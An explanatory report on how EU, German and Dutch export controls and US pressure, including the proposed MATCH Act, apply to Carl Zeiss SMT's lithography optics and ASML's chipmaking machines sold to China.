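# Carl Zeiss SMT and export controls on chipmaking optics: German and Dutch rules and US pressure over China

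## What does Zeiss SMT make, and which lithography optics are on the international control lists?

Carl Zeiss SMT, based in Oberkochen in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, makes the optics for lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers to make computer chips. Its closest partner is ASML, a Dutch company that builds these machines. ASML is the only company that makes machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which prints the most advanced chips, and every one of them contains Zeiss mirrors. Since about 2019, the United States has pressed European governments to keep such equipment out of China, first EUV machines and later some older machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV).

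Most of the argument has been about finished machines, which leave Europe from the Netherlands. It is less obvious whether a Zeiss lens or mirror needs an export licence. That depends on a few lines in a European list of controlled goods and on whether the part leaves the EU by itself.

Zeiss SMT (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology) is one of four segments of the Zeiss group, which also sells microscopes, surgical equipment and spectacle lenses. The group had revenue of almost €12 billion in the year to September 2025, according to ZEISS's *AIMS® EUV 3.0* (2026), and the Carl Zeiss Foundation owns the holding company outright. ASML holds 24.9% of Zeiss SMT, according to Kwon's *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과"* (2026) on the Korean news site iNews24.

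Besides lithography optics, Zeiss SMT makes photomask systems and process control tools. A photomask is the plate that carries the master pattern for one layer of a chip, and a flaw in it ends up on every chip printed from it. Zeiss's AIMS EUV tool lights an EUV mask the way the lithography machine will, to show whether a defect would print. Process control tools measure and inspect during chip production. Zeiss sells its EUV optics to ASML but its AIMS tools to chip manufacturers around the world, a difference that matters for licensing.

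### How the optics work

ZEISS's *High-NA-EUV* (2024) compares a lithography machine to a slide projector. A source supplies light, which an illumination system shapes and directs at the mask. Projection optics then collect the light coming from the mask and form a shrunken image of the pattern on the wafer, which has a light-sensitive coating. The machine shifts the wafer and exposes the next patch, and the process repeats with a new mask for the next layer.

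The projection optics in a DUV machine are mainly lenses. The more capable models use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), which still passes through very pure glass. The finest pattern they can print depends on the wavelength and on the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics gather. Fine detail in the mask sends light off at steep angles, so a lens that doesn't collect that light loses the detail. The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air. Immersion DUV machines put water between the last lens and the wafer, which lets steeper rays through and raises the numerical aperture to 1.35.

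EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass and air absorb it, so the light travels through a vacuum and only mirrors steer it. A single surface reflects almost none of this light, so Zeiss coats its mirrors with more than 100 layers of silicon and molybdenum, each a few atomic layers thick. Every boundary reflects a little, and the layers are spaced so that these reflections add up. The surface must also be extremely smooth. Peter Kürz, who heads the High-NA EUV business at ZEISS, says that if a mirror were enlarged to the area of Germany, its worst unevenness would be under a tenth of a millimetre.

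High-NA EUV, the newest generation, has a numerical aperture of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for earlier EUV machines. The larger aperture requires larger optics. The illumination system of a standard EUV machine has 15,000 parts and weighs 1.5 tonnes, according to ZEISS's *Extremely precise, extremely successful* (2025). Its High-NA successor has about 25,000 parts and weighs more than six tonnes, and the projection optics add another 40,000 parts and twelve tonnes. No existing instrument could check the mirrors, so Zeiss and ASML developed one that weighs 150 tonnes.

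Without its optics, a lithography machine cannot form an image on the wafer. ASML cannot buy equivalent EUV optics from anyone but Zeiss, and Zeiss describes its EUV systems as unique to ASML. A government with authority over either company's exports could therefore, in principle, stop an EUV machine from reaching a customer.

### Licences, and the list behind them

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a recipient abroad, so an item that needs one is not necessarily banned. In 2024 EU member states authorised €77.6 billion of exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses, equal to 3% of all goods the EU exported, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). National authorities decide on licences, and in Germany this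 is the job of BAFA, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control. *EU Dual-Use Regulation*, a guide from the German optics industry association SPECTARIS, explains that general authorisations spare exporters a separate application for many shipments to close partner countries; China is not one of them.

Much of the list of items needing a licence comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 states agree on which arms and dual-use items to control. Russia is a member, but China is not. Each member has to put the list into domestic law because the arrangement is not a treaty and has no legal force of its own.

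EU states share one dual-use list, Annex I of Regulation (EU) 2021/821, which combines the Wassenaar items with those of the regimes for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological goods. The European Commission revises it, usually once a year, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within two months. The revised list is then binding in all 27 member states. Exporting a listed item from the EU always requires authorisation, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a notice from the trade-software company AEB.

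The entries below use the wording of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), in force from 15 November 2025. A newer version replaced it on 20 November 2026. AEB describes the changes for chipmaking equipment as additions, including equipment for EUV lithography and EUV masks.

### The two tests in entry 3B001

Lithography machines are in entry 3B001, where 3 stands for electronics and B for test, inspection and production equipment. A machine that prints wafers with light needs a licence under this entry if it meets either of two conditions. The first is a light source with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. The second is a minimum resolvable feature size of 45 nanometres or less, which the exporter works out from a formula:

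minimum resolvable feature size = (wavelength in nanometres × K) ÷ numerical aperture, where K = 0.35

K represents every factor besides wavelength and aperture that affects how fine a pattern is, such as the light-sensitive coating and the angle of illumination. Factories achieve different values in practice, but the regulation fixes one so that every exporter calculates the same result for the same machine.

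EUV machines meet the wavelength condition in entry 3B001 because their 13.5-nanometre wavelength is shorter than 193 nanometres, so the resolution formula isn't needed. Immersion DUV machines, the most capable DUV machines in the world, are outside the entry. Their wavelength is 193 nanometres, and the condition covers only shorter ones. The formula gives them a resolution of 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, which is too coarse for the 45-nanometre threshold.

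As long as K stays at 0.35, no water-based immersion machine can meet the test, even with better lenses. Reaching 45 nanometres with 193-nanometre light would require a numerical aperture of 1.50. The aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of the liquid under the lens, which is about 1.44 for water at this wavelength.

The choice of K matters because 0.35 understates how finely a machine can print, which favours the exporter. The physical limit for a single exposure is 0.25, at which the same immersion machine resolves about 36 nanometres. Chipmakers can print even finer features by splitting one layer over several exposures. Entry 3B001 ranks machines sensibly by wavelength and aperture, but it is a poor guide to what a skilled factory can do with them. Governments that wanted to restrict immersion DUV could not rely on it and had to write national rules, as the Netherlands did in 2023.

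### Why Wassenaar did not close the gap

Changing one constant in the Wassenaar list would have been enough on paper, but Wassenaar works by consensus, so any member can block an amendment. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, dates Russia's use of that veto from 2022, when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the memorandum accompanying the 2025 list, the European Commission (2025) also blamed Russia's behaviour for the difficulty of reaching agreement in the control regimes. Russia has been a target of Western technology controls since 2022, so it has little reason to help tighten them.

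Several states responded with national lists. *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*, a set of slides on EU policy, warns of a patchwork within the single market, where an item needs a licence in one member state but not in a neighbouring one. To avoid this, the Commission had proposed in a White Paper of January 2024 to put the blocked items on the EU list anyway.

The legal route is slightly awkward because the Commission's power to amend the list depends on commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes, and the Wassenaar Arrangement had not adopted the new controls. The Commission acted after the member states informed it on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, a note from the University of Liège's European Studies Unit,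 describes the new controls as responses to risks, endorsed by EU states after the regimes could not agree unanimously. Neither the Parliament nor the Council stopped the act. The new entries have numbers in the 500s, and Hogan Lovells identifies them as the first items on the EU list that the regimes had not agreed.

One of them, 3B501, also covers lithography. It repeats the wavelength condition, so EUV machines now fall under two entries. For machines at 193 nanometres or longer, it keeps the 45-nanometre threshold but lowers K to 0.25 and adds the condition that overlay error be 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay is the accuracy with which a machine places a new pattern on top of one it printed earlier. With typical apertures for each kind of machine, the two entries apply as follows.

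| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Feature size at K = 0.35 | Under 3B001? | Feature size at K = 0.25 | Under 3B501? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8.6 nm | Yes | 6.1 nm | Yes |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 14.3 nm | Yes | 10.2 nm | Yes |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 50.0 nm | No | 35.7 nm | If overlay is 1.50 nm or less |
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 72.6 nm | No | 51.9 nm | No |

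The EU list has covered the newer immersion machines since November 2025. It distinguishes them from older immersion models by overlay, a measure of how accurately a machine places its patterns. The older models can have the same aperture and calculated feature size but are less accurate, and they are still left to national rules. The Wassenaar gap remains in any country outside the EU that copies the Wassenaar list without additions.

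### Optics and know-how apart from the machine

A lens or mirror shipped separately can need its own licence if it was made for a listed machine. Neither 3B001 nor 3B501 mentions lenses or mirrors for lithography machines, but the headings of both cover manufacturing equipment and "specially designed components and accessories therefor".

EUV optics are a clear case, because EUV machines are on the list and Zeiss builds these mirror systems for ASML's machines. DUV optics are harder to classify. Before November 2025, even immersion lenses were outside the EU list, because the machines they went into were not on it. The list now covers a lens specially designed for a machine under 3B501, but it separates newer immersion machines from older ones by overlay, which depends on the whole machine, including the table that moves the wafer. If the same lens fits both an older and a newer model, it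 is unclear whether it is specially designed for the newer one. The regulation puts its defined terms in double quotation marks, and "specially designed" has none, so the exporter and the licensing authority have to settle such cases on the facts.

Two general notes at the front of the list address ways around the controls. Under the first, a used item, such as a second-hand projection system, is treated the same as a new one. Under the second, an exporter should not defeat the controls by shipping a listed component inside an unlisted product, if the component is the product's principal element and could feasibly be removed.

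Entry 3E001 covers "technology" for developing or producing the equipment in 3B001 and 3B501. The regulation's definition of technology includes drawings, specifications and process instructions. The control extends to technology "required" for that purpose, which is roughly the know-how responsible for the performance that put the machine on the list. This would include a recipe for polishing an EUV mirror to its final smoothness, but not ordinary workshop practice. Required technology stays under control even when someone wants to use it for an unlisted product. Sending a file abroad can be an export, just as shipping equipment can, which matters for a company with service sites in China, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

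The control exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. Zeiss says more than 2,000 of its patents underlie High-NA EUV, and anyone can read the published ones, so the control protects the knowledge Zeiss has kept out of them. Another exception covers the minimum information needed to install, run, maintain or repair a machine that is unlisted or already has its export licence. This exception applies only to information. A replacement lens for the same machine is still a component, and the heading's wording covers it.

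The latest update to the EU's export controls may also cover some of Zeiss's mask tools. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists equipment for inspecting EUV masks among the additions. That description fits the AIMS EUV line, but whether a given model is covered depends on the technical parameters in the entry.

### From Oberkochen to Veldhoven

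All of these entries apply to exports, meaning goods leaving the EU. Listed goods can normally move between member states without a licence, but there is an exception. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) explains that especially sensitive items on a much shorter list, Annex IV, need authorisation even for transfers within the EU. Lithography equipment is not in Annex IV.

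Zeiss can therefore send a complete set of EUV optics from Oberkochen to ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven without an export licence from BAFA, although it would need one to send the same optics directly from Germany to China. In the Netherlands, ASML builds the optics into a larger machine. ASML is that machine's exporter, so it applies for the licence, and officials in The Hague then decide whether the machine may leave Europe with Zeiss's mirrors inside.

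## How did US pressure change what the Netherlands lets ASML sell to China?

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, although the Dutch government granted a licence for one in 2018. Reuters reported in January 2020 that US officials had begun lobbying against the sale soon after the Dutch issued the licence, and that in 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and White House staff had raised it with Prime Minister Mark Rutte. The licence expired that summer and the Dutch government did not renew it.

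The Dutch government could block EUV sales to China without a new law by withholding a licence, because EUV machines and the parts specially designed for them were already on the Wassenaar and EU control lists. ASML has had no EUV machines to service in Chinese factories because none has received one from the company.

US officials had first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The United States claims control over a foreign-made product if controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value, normally 25% for goods going to China. According to Reuters, the Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and found that its American parts fell below that share, so US officials had to try to persuade the Dutch government to block the sale.

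### From EUV to immersion DUV

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The rules also stopped US citizens and residents from supporting those factories without a licence, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. But ASML could still sell immersion DUV machines from Veldhoven. American toolmakers complained that they were losing Chinese business while Dutch and Japanese companies faced no comparable limits.

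In January 2023 the US, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding on narrowing that gap. They never published its terms, which are best inferred from what each government did next. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. A Dutch regulation on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment took effect on 1 September. It relies on a provision of EU law that lets a member state control unlisted dual-use items on public security grounds.

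The Dutch regulation covered ASML's immersion machines from the NXT:2000i onwards, along with related software and technology. It identified the machines by feature size and by an overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less, an approach the EU list adopted two years later. ASML also needed licences for some servicing and spare parts in China. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the Dutch government would probably let some of these licences lapse at the end of that year.

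The Dutch government also partly revoked a licence it had already granted for shipments of ASML's NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines. ASML disclosed the decision on 1 January 2024 and said it affected a small number of Chinese customers.

The Dutch regulation did not cover two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, because their overlay is less accurate. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department targeted them directly by cutting the US-content threshold for its export rules from 25% to zero. The change applied to lithography machines with an overlay error above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres that were going to factories making advanced chips. A single controlled American part was now enough to bring such a machine under US rules, and ASML's machines contain American parts.

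The zero threshold had an exception for machines that the exporting country had put on its own control list. The Dutch government used this exception on 7 September 2024 by extending its regulation to the two older models. ASML called this a technical change, since it would now apply to the Dutch government for licences it had previously needed from the US government. The Dutch requirement is broader in one respect, because it covers sales to any Chinese factory.

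The Foreign Direct Product Rule gives the United States a second way to claim jurisdiction over a Dutch machine, however little of its value comes from American parts. The rule can apply to a product anywhere in the world if it results directly from certain American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose main equipment does. In December 2024 the Commerce Department wrote a version for chipmaking equipment that also covers machines containing chips made with American tools, as almost all modern machines do. It exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and some thirty other countries, but US officials could withdraw that exemption.

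Later Dutch and EU changes affected ASML's lithography sales less. From 1 April 2025 the Netherlands required licences for more measuring and inspection equipment. This rule applies to exporters in the Netherlands, so it does not cover Zeiss's German factories. That November, the newer immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and its successors, moved from the Dutch regulation to the EU list, while the 1970i and 1980i stayed under the Dutch regulation.

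ASML's sales to China grew through most of this period, from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports. China provided 36% of revenue in 2024. Part of the rise came from ASML filling a backlog of orders for machines that were still legal to ship. China's share has since fallen to about 20%, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese site Yam News.

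### What the MATCH Act would do

A bill before the US Congress would give allied governments a deadline to block most of those remaining sales. The House version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), dates from 2 April, and the Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), dates from 13 April. Both have Republican and Democratic sponsors.

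Under the Senate bill, the Commerce and State departments would have 60 days to list the equipment and factories it covers. Meanwhile, they would ask each allied government to refuse licences to export the listed equipment to anywhere in China, and to stop the listed factories from receiving any supplies or servicing covered by US export law. After 150 days, they would have to certify for each country either that its government had adopted controls with the same practical effect or that diplomacy had failed. Where diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would impose the controls itself. It could claim jurisdiction over the foreign machines or forbid the use of essential American components in machines bound for China.

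Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only if the defence and energy secretaries agreed and the allied government was already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls.

The equipment list must include all immersion DUV machines. The House bill adds "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", which would remove the Dutch and EU distinction between newer and older models. The bills also cover any chipmaking equipment that China and other "countries of concern" can't make in sufficient quantity and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The Senate bill defines sufficient quantity as 75% of those countries' current demand.

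The listed factories would include Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips and every plant owned by certain companies, including Huawei and Hua Hong, regardless of what it makes. The countrywide ban exempts existing plants in China owned by companies based elsewhere.

The servicing provisions would affect ASML's existing customers soonest. Both bills define servicing to include calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Lithography machines need regular servicing to stay accurate, so without it, machines that ASML sold legally years ago would gradually degrade.

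### Whether the bill reaches German optics

As introduced, both bills would very probably count Germany as an allied supplier country, which they define as any country that produces covered equipment and isn't a country of concern. Their official titles refer to chipmaking equipment "and components therefor", and their definitions of covered equipment include "a component therefor". Making a covered component would therefore be enough for Germany to qualify, even if no German company built a complete lithography machine.

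Zeiss's EUV optics fit the description of something China cannot make at comparable quality. They must also be an "applicable item", meaning one that US export law covers or could be made to cover. The bills count any product with more than zero American content, and any product containing chips that are presumed to come from American technology. A bare mirror might contain nothing American, but a projection system with sensors, motors and control electronics would probably meet at least one of these tests.

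The House bill is more direct because it presumes that equipment and components in entry 3B001 of the US control list are covered unless officials decide otherwise. Lithography machines are under 3B001 on the US list too.

Zeiss could still send optics to Veldhoven, because the controls cover exports to China and the other countries of concern. They would affect replacement optics sent directly to China, service work there, and perhaps the mask tools that Zeiss itself sells to chipmakers. US officials, who pressed Berlin in 2024, would also have a statutory reason to do so again, this time with a deadline.

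### The House rewrite and the defence bill

Baumgartner, the Republican who sponsors the House bill, offered a softer version when the Foreign Affairs Committee took it up. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies more time and officials more discretion. It also lists optics among the components that officials must consider as possible "key chokepoint" equipment. If officials decided that optics don't qualify, they would have to explain why to Congress.

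| | House bill as introduced | House substitute | Senate bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 90 days |
| Assessment of allies | One certificate for all, or a list of those falling short | One certificate for all, or a list of those falling short | A separate certificate for each country |
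| Servicing at listed factories | Licence needed, policy of denial | Licence needed | Licence needed, policy of denial |
| Optics | Covered if they meet the definition of a component | Named for review | Covered if they meet the definition of a component |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years | None |

The committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment had by then removed a blanket ban on one kind of etching tool but left the core proposals in place.

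Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which often carries measures that would struggle to pass alone. In June, Baumgartner offered a text close to the substitute as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would have officials consult allies on the equipment list and would allow confidential certifications, which might make it easier for a foreign government to comply quietly. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the MATCH Act would be in the Senate manager's amendment, a package of additions to that chamber's defence bill.

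By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The think tank American Compass has published a letter urging congressional leaders to keep the chip controls in the final version. Congress is due to vote later in December, while Republicans still hold both chambers (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*).

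The bill's effect on ASML depends largely on which text goes into that version. Darroch describes the bill as barring ASML from servicing machines it has already sold in China. That is a fair reading of the Senate text, but the House substitute requires a licence for servicing and doesn't tell officials to refuse it.

### The case for alignment

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, presents the bill as a way to close the gap between US and allied rules by getting the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers to match restrictions that American companies already face. When only one supplier country applies a control, its companies lose sales and the control may deny China very little. The House substitute reflects this concern by specifying that nothing in it directs officials to adopt controls that allies don't match.

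Supporters also object to China buying what it needs to replace its foreign suppliers. Both bills include the argument that Chinese toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied components. Senator Pete Ricketts, who leads the Senate bill, thinks the United States must keep advanced equipment out of China to hold back its domestic chip industry, 葉 reports. A lens or a light source can matter as much to that goal as a finished machine.

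The U.S. Senate version of the bill favours a diplomatic agreement over coercion, calling such an agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". The bill's supporters can point out that allied controls have tended to follow American pressure, and that after years of talks Chinese buyers can still get older immersion machines with a Dutch licence.

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised a more serious concern, that EUV technology had reached China. ASML denied it. If he was right, European controls had failed where they were meant to be strictest. But EUV technology already needed a licence, so a leak would be a stronger argument for better enforcement than for banning older DUV machines.

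### The case for Dutch control

Dutch ministers have fought the bill since the spring. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reports that foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma came away irritated from a visit to Washington in June, the second by Dutch cabinet members in a short period. That same month, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains. Darroch writes that the government hoped this would show Congress that it was a reliable partner and that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary.

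In November the Dutch government called the reach of a US bill over ASML's China sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an obvious interest in the dispute.

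The Senate bill would limit Dutch sovereignty over export licensing. Current Dutch rules let officials weigh the machine, the buyer and the likely use before granting or refusing a licence. Under the bill, the Netherlands could keep this system only if it refused the licences that US law required it to refuse. Dutch voters can remove a minister who makes a bad licensing decision, but they have no such power over the US Commerce Department.

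IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. According to Darroch, JPMorgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because it expected the restrictions to take effect. American toolmakers have already borne similar losses, so ASML's losses alone are a weak argument against the restrictions in Congress. But they explain why the Netherlands, whose largest company is ASML, wants to decide for itself what ASML may sell to China.

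Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands when EU trade ministers met on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state agency's summary of reporting by POLITICO. Sjoerdsma told US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who joined by video, that the two countries' cooperation on export controls was world-class and that they shouldn't put it at risk, Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026) reports. The ministers also discussed how to respond if the Match Act passes, though Sjoerdsma would not say which measures they were considering. Greer could offer little because the decision is up to Congress.

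EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said after the meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said the existing European controls were effective, with "no leakage", as Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports. Lutnick's allegation directly contradicts that claim, but most of the American complaint is about machines that ASML may sell to China with a licence, and even perfect enforcement of the Dutch rules would not stop those sales.

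## Does Germany control Zeiss's optics directly, and should it?

Germany already controls some of Zeiss's optics. Zeiss needs a licence from BAFA to ship any item on the EU dual-use list from Oberkochen to China, and since November 2025 that list has covered optics for the newer immersion machines as well as for EUV. But Germany has put no lithography equipment or optics on its own national list. Zeiss can therefore usually ship optics for ASML's older immersion machines from Germany to China without a licence, although the Netherlands requires one for the machines themselves.

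### What BAFA has to license

Direct exports of EUV optics to China already need a BAFA licence under the EU list, so a German national control on them would add nothing. There is also little lawful demand for them in China, where ASML has never delivered an EUV machine.

Whether Germany directly controls immersion DUV optics depends on the machine they were made for. A lens specially designed for the NXT:2000i or a later model has needed a licence since 15 November 2025. For the two years before that, the Dutch government required a licence for the machine, but German law didn't list the lens. German law still doesn't list lenses for the older NXT:1970i or 1980i.

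The same division applies to spare parts, with two complications. First, Germany has a general authorisation for spare parts on the EU list, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), a compilation of national export rules. Zeiss would not need to apply separately to send a spare lens to China if the shipment met the authorisation's conditions. Second, Zeiss may send a spare lens to ASML, which then forwards it to China. Germany can require a licence even for a shipment within the EU if the exporter knows that a controlled item will end up outside the EU without being processed on the way. Optics that ASML builds into a new machine should not fall under this rule, but a spare lens that only passes through Veldhoven might.

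Zeiss sells its photomask tools directly to chipmakers, so Germany is the exporting country and Dutch licensing does not apply. The newest version of the EU list, which replaced the 2025 one on 20 November 2026, appears to cover equipment for inspecting EUV masks. The German list has no entry for tools that check DUV masks, so these are controlled only if a given model meets the specifications in an EU entry. The closest German entry covers scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips, including those that can recover a chip's design, but only if they meet seven technical conditions. The Zeiss group makes electron microscopes, but they are a separate product from its mask tools and lithography optics.

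Unlisted goods can still need a licence under a catch-all clause, which applies because of how the buyer may use them. The EU's main clause covers weapons of mass destruction and military uses in countries under an arms embargo. It is doubtful that the military part applies to China, because the EU's embargo on China is a declaration that European leaders made in 1989. The regulation counts only embargoes imposed by a decision or common position of the EU Council, by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or by the UN Security Council. Fifteen member states, not including Germany or the Netherlands, also require a licence when the exporter merely suspects that the goods will be put to one of the uses the clause covers.

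Article 10 of the EU regulation gives BAFA another option. If one member state has put an item on its published national list, another can require a licence for the same item by telling its exporter that the shipment may threaten public security. BAFA could therefore require licences for items on the Dutch list without any new German law. The government can also block an individual transaction under section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, for example to protect Germany's essential security interests, but such an order lapses after six months unless an ordinance replaces it. Both powers depend on officials learning of a shipment before it leaves, whereas a control list requires the exporter to apply for a licence.

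### What Berlin added in 2024 and 2025

Germany keeps its national export control list in an annex to the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance (AWV), which the federal government can amend without a new act of parliament. In July 2024, the Bundesregierung's *Einundzwanzigste Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (2024) added licence requirements for certain dry-etching machines, which remove material from a wafer, and for the electron microscopes described above. It also covered quantum computers, chips and equipment for extremely low temperatures, and know-how for gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the newest chips.

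The new entries apply to exports to almost anywhere outside the EU, including China. The government expected they would produce only a few dozen cases, because few German companies work in these fields. The government left out lithography machines and their optics, even though US officials had raised Zeiss's shipments with Berlin three months earlier.

The next amendment, the Bundesregierung's *Zweiundzwanzigste Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (2025), again left out lithography. It took effect on 1 November 2025, according to VDMA, the German machinery industry association. It mainly updated the arms list and the penalties for breaching sanctions. Two chip-related software entries no longer apply to exports to close partner countries. The rules for exporting chipmaking equipment to China did not change.

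The EU compilation of May 2026 confirms that Germany has no national entry for lithography. It also mentions the Dutch order on advanced chipmaking equipment, under which the Netherlands controls at least the older immersion machines, which Germany doesn't. Since April 2025 the Netherlands has also required licences for measuring and inspection equipment, a second difference for any of this equipment that the EU list has not since added.

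### The American request

In 2023, before anyone publicly mentioned Zeiss in connection with export controls, the German government discussed whether to restrict exports of chipmaking chemicals to China. The German companies Merck and BASF supply these chemicals. Chancellor Olaf Scholz had still not taken a position by spring 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *US calls for Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan to tighten chip curbs*.

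That report, from March 2024, also described a US request that Germany get Zeiss to pull back from shipping optical components to China. The Biden administration hoped Germany and South Korea would join its existing arrangement with the Netherlands and Japan before the G7 summit in June. US officials were worried that Chinese factories could keep restricted machines running with foreign spare parts and repairs. Dutch officials also hoped Germany would join. They had accepted controls on their largest company and had an interest in Germany accepting controls on that company's main supplier.

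In April a US delegation went to The Hague and then to Berlin. Officials in Scholz's chancellery neither supported nor rejected the proposal, according to Bloomberg's *US Faces Pushback on More China Chip Curbs as Election Nears* (2024). They pointed to the chancellor's trip to China, which was to begin that weekend with Zeiss chief executive Karl Lamprecht in the business delegation. A Zeiss spokeswoman said only that the company was in contact with ASML and officials. Dutch officials told the Americans that it was too early for new measures and that they wanted to see how the recent ones worked.

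It isn't clear which shipments the Americans had in mind. Zeiss has since said that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, which would leave it little to withhold. The request may have concerned Zeiss's mask tools or replacement optics it supplied through ASML, or American officials may have misunderstood the arrangement.

Friedrich Merz succeeded Scholz in May 2025. Later that month Germany and the other member states confirmed the commitments that put newer immersion machines on the EU list, though officials must have done most of the preparation under Scholz. That step did more to bring Zeiss's DUV optics under German licensing than either of Germany's own amendments. The Merz government then left lithography out of its October 2025 amendment, and in November 2026 it backed the Dutch against the MATCH Act. So far it has accepted controls agreed across the EU without adding a German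 one for optics.

### What a German control would be for

The legal gap is a good reason to consider a direct German control on the optics. The EU list separates newer immersion machines from older ones by overlay, and a lens doesn't have an overlay error of its own. Two lenses of similar quality can therefore have different legal status because ASML paired them with different stages, the tables that move the wafer.

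This matters more if someone in China can improve the stage. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese factories have obtained better stages, sensors and optical elements through secondary channels. An upgraded machine could exceed its original specification with a lens that never needed an export licence. Germany could close this gap by adding immersion projection optics to its export control list, defined by wavelength and numerical aperture, which are properties of the optics themselves.

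Supporters of a German control can also appeal to fairness between allies. The Netherlands has taken most of the diplomatic and commercial risk of restricting European lithography, and Germany would take on some of it by requiring licences for optics and mask tools. But if Zeiss really sells no lithography optics directly to China, licensing them would expose Germany to little risk and relieve the Dutch of very little. A rule on DUV mask tools would contribute more, because Zeiss sells those tools itself.

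A third reason is to keep the decision in Europe. The US can withdraw the exemption that keeps German exports outside its 2024 chip-equipment rule, and the MATCH Act would put formal pressure on supplier countries. If Germany already had its own rule, US officials would find it harder to claim that diplomacy had failed, though the rule might not satisfy them. The bills call for refusing exports of covered equipment to anywhere in China, whereas a licensing rule lets BAFA approve them. If Germany adopted only a licensing rule, its exports could fall under both German and American controls.

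### Why Berlin has held back

The simplest objection to direct German control is that the Dutch government already decides whether a finished machine may go to China. This is convincing for new machines, since a second licence for the lens inside would only add paperwork, but it is less convincing for spare optics and doesn't apply to mask tools.

Chinese retaliation is a more serious concern. VDMA notes that Beijing tightened its export controls on rare earths in April and October 2025, which significantly affected German machinery makers. Chinese retaliation against another country can also hurt Germany. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in autumn 2025, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and German carmakers warned of production stoppages. Staying out of the lithography dispute therefore only partly protects Germany, but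 a rule that named Zeiss's main products would still give Beijing a direct reason to single out German companies.

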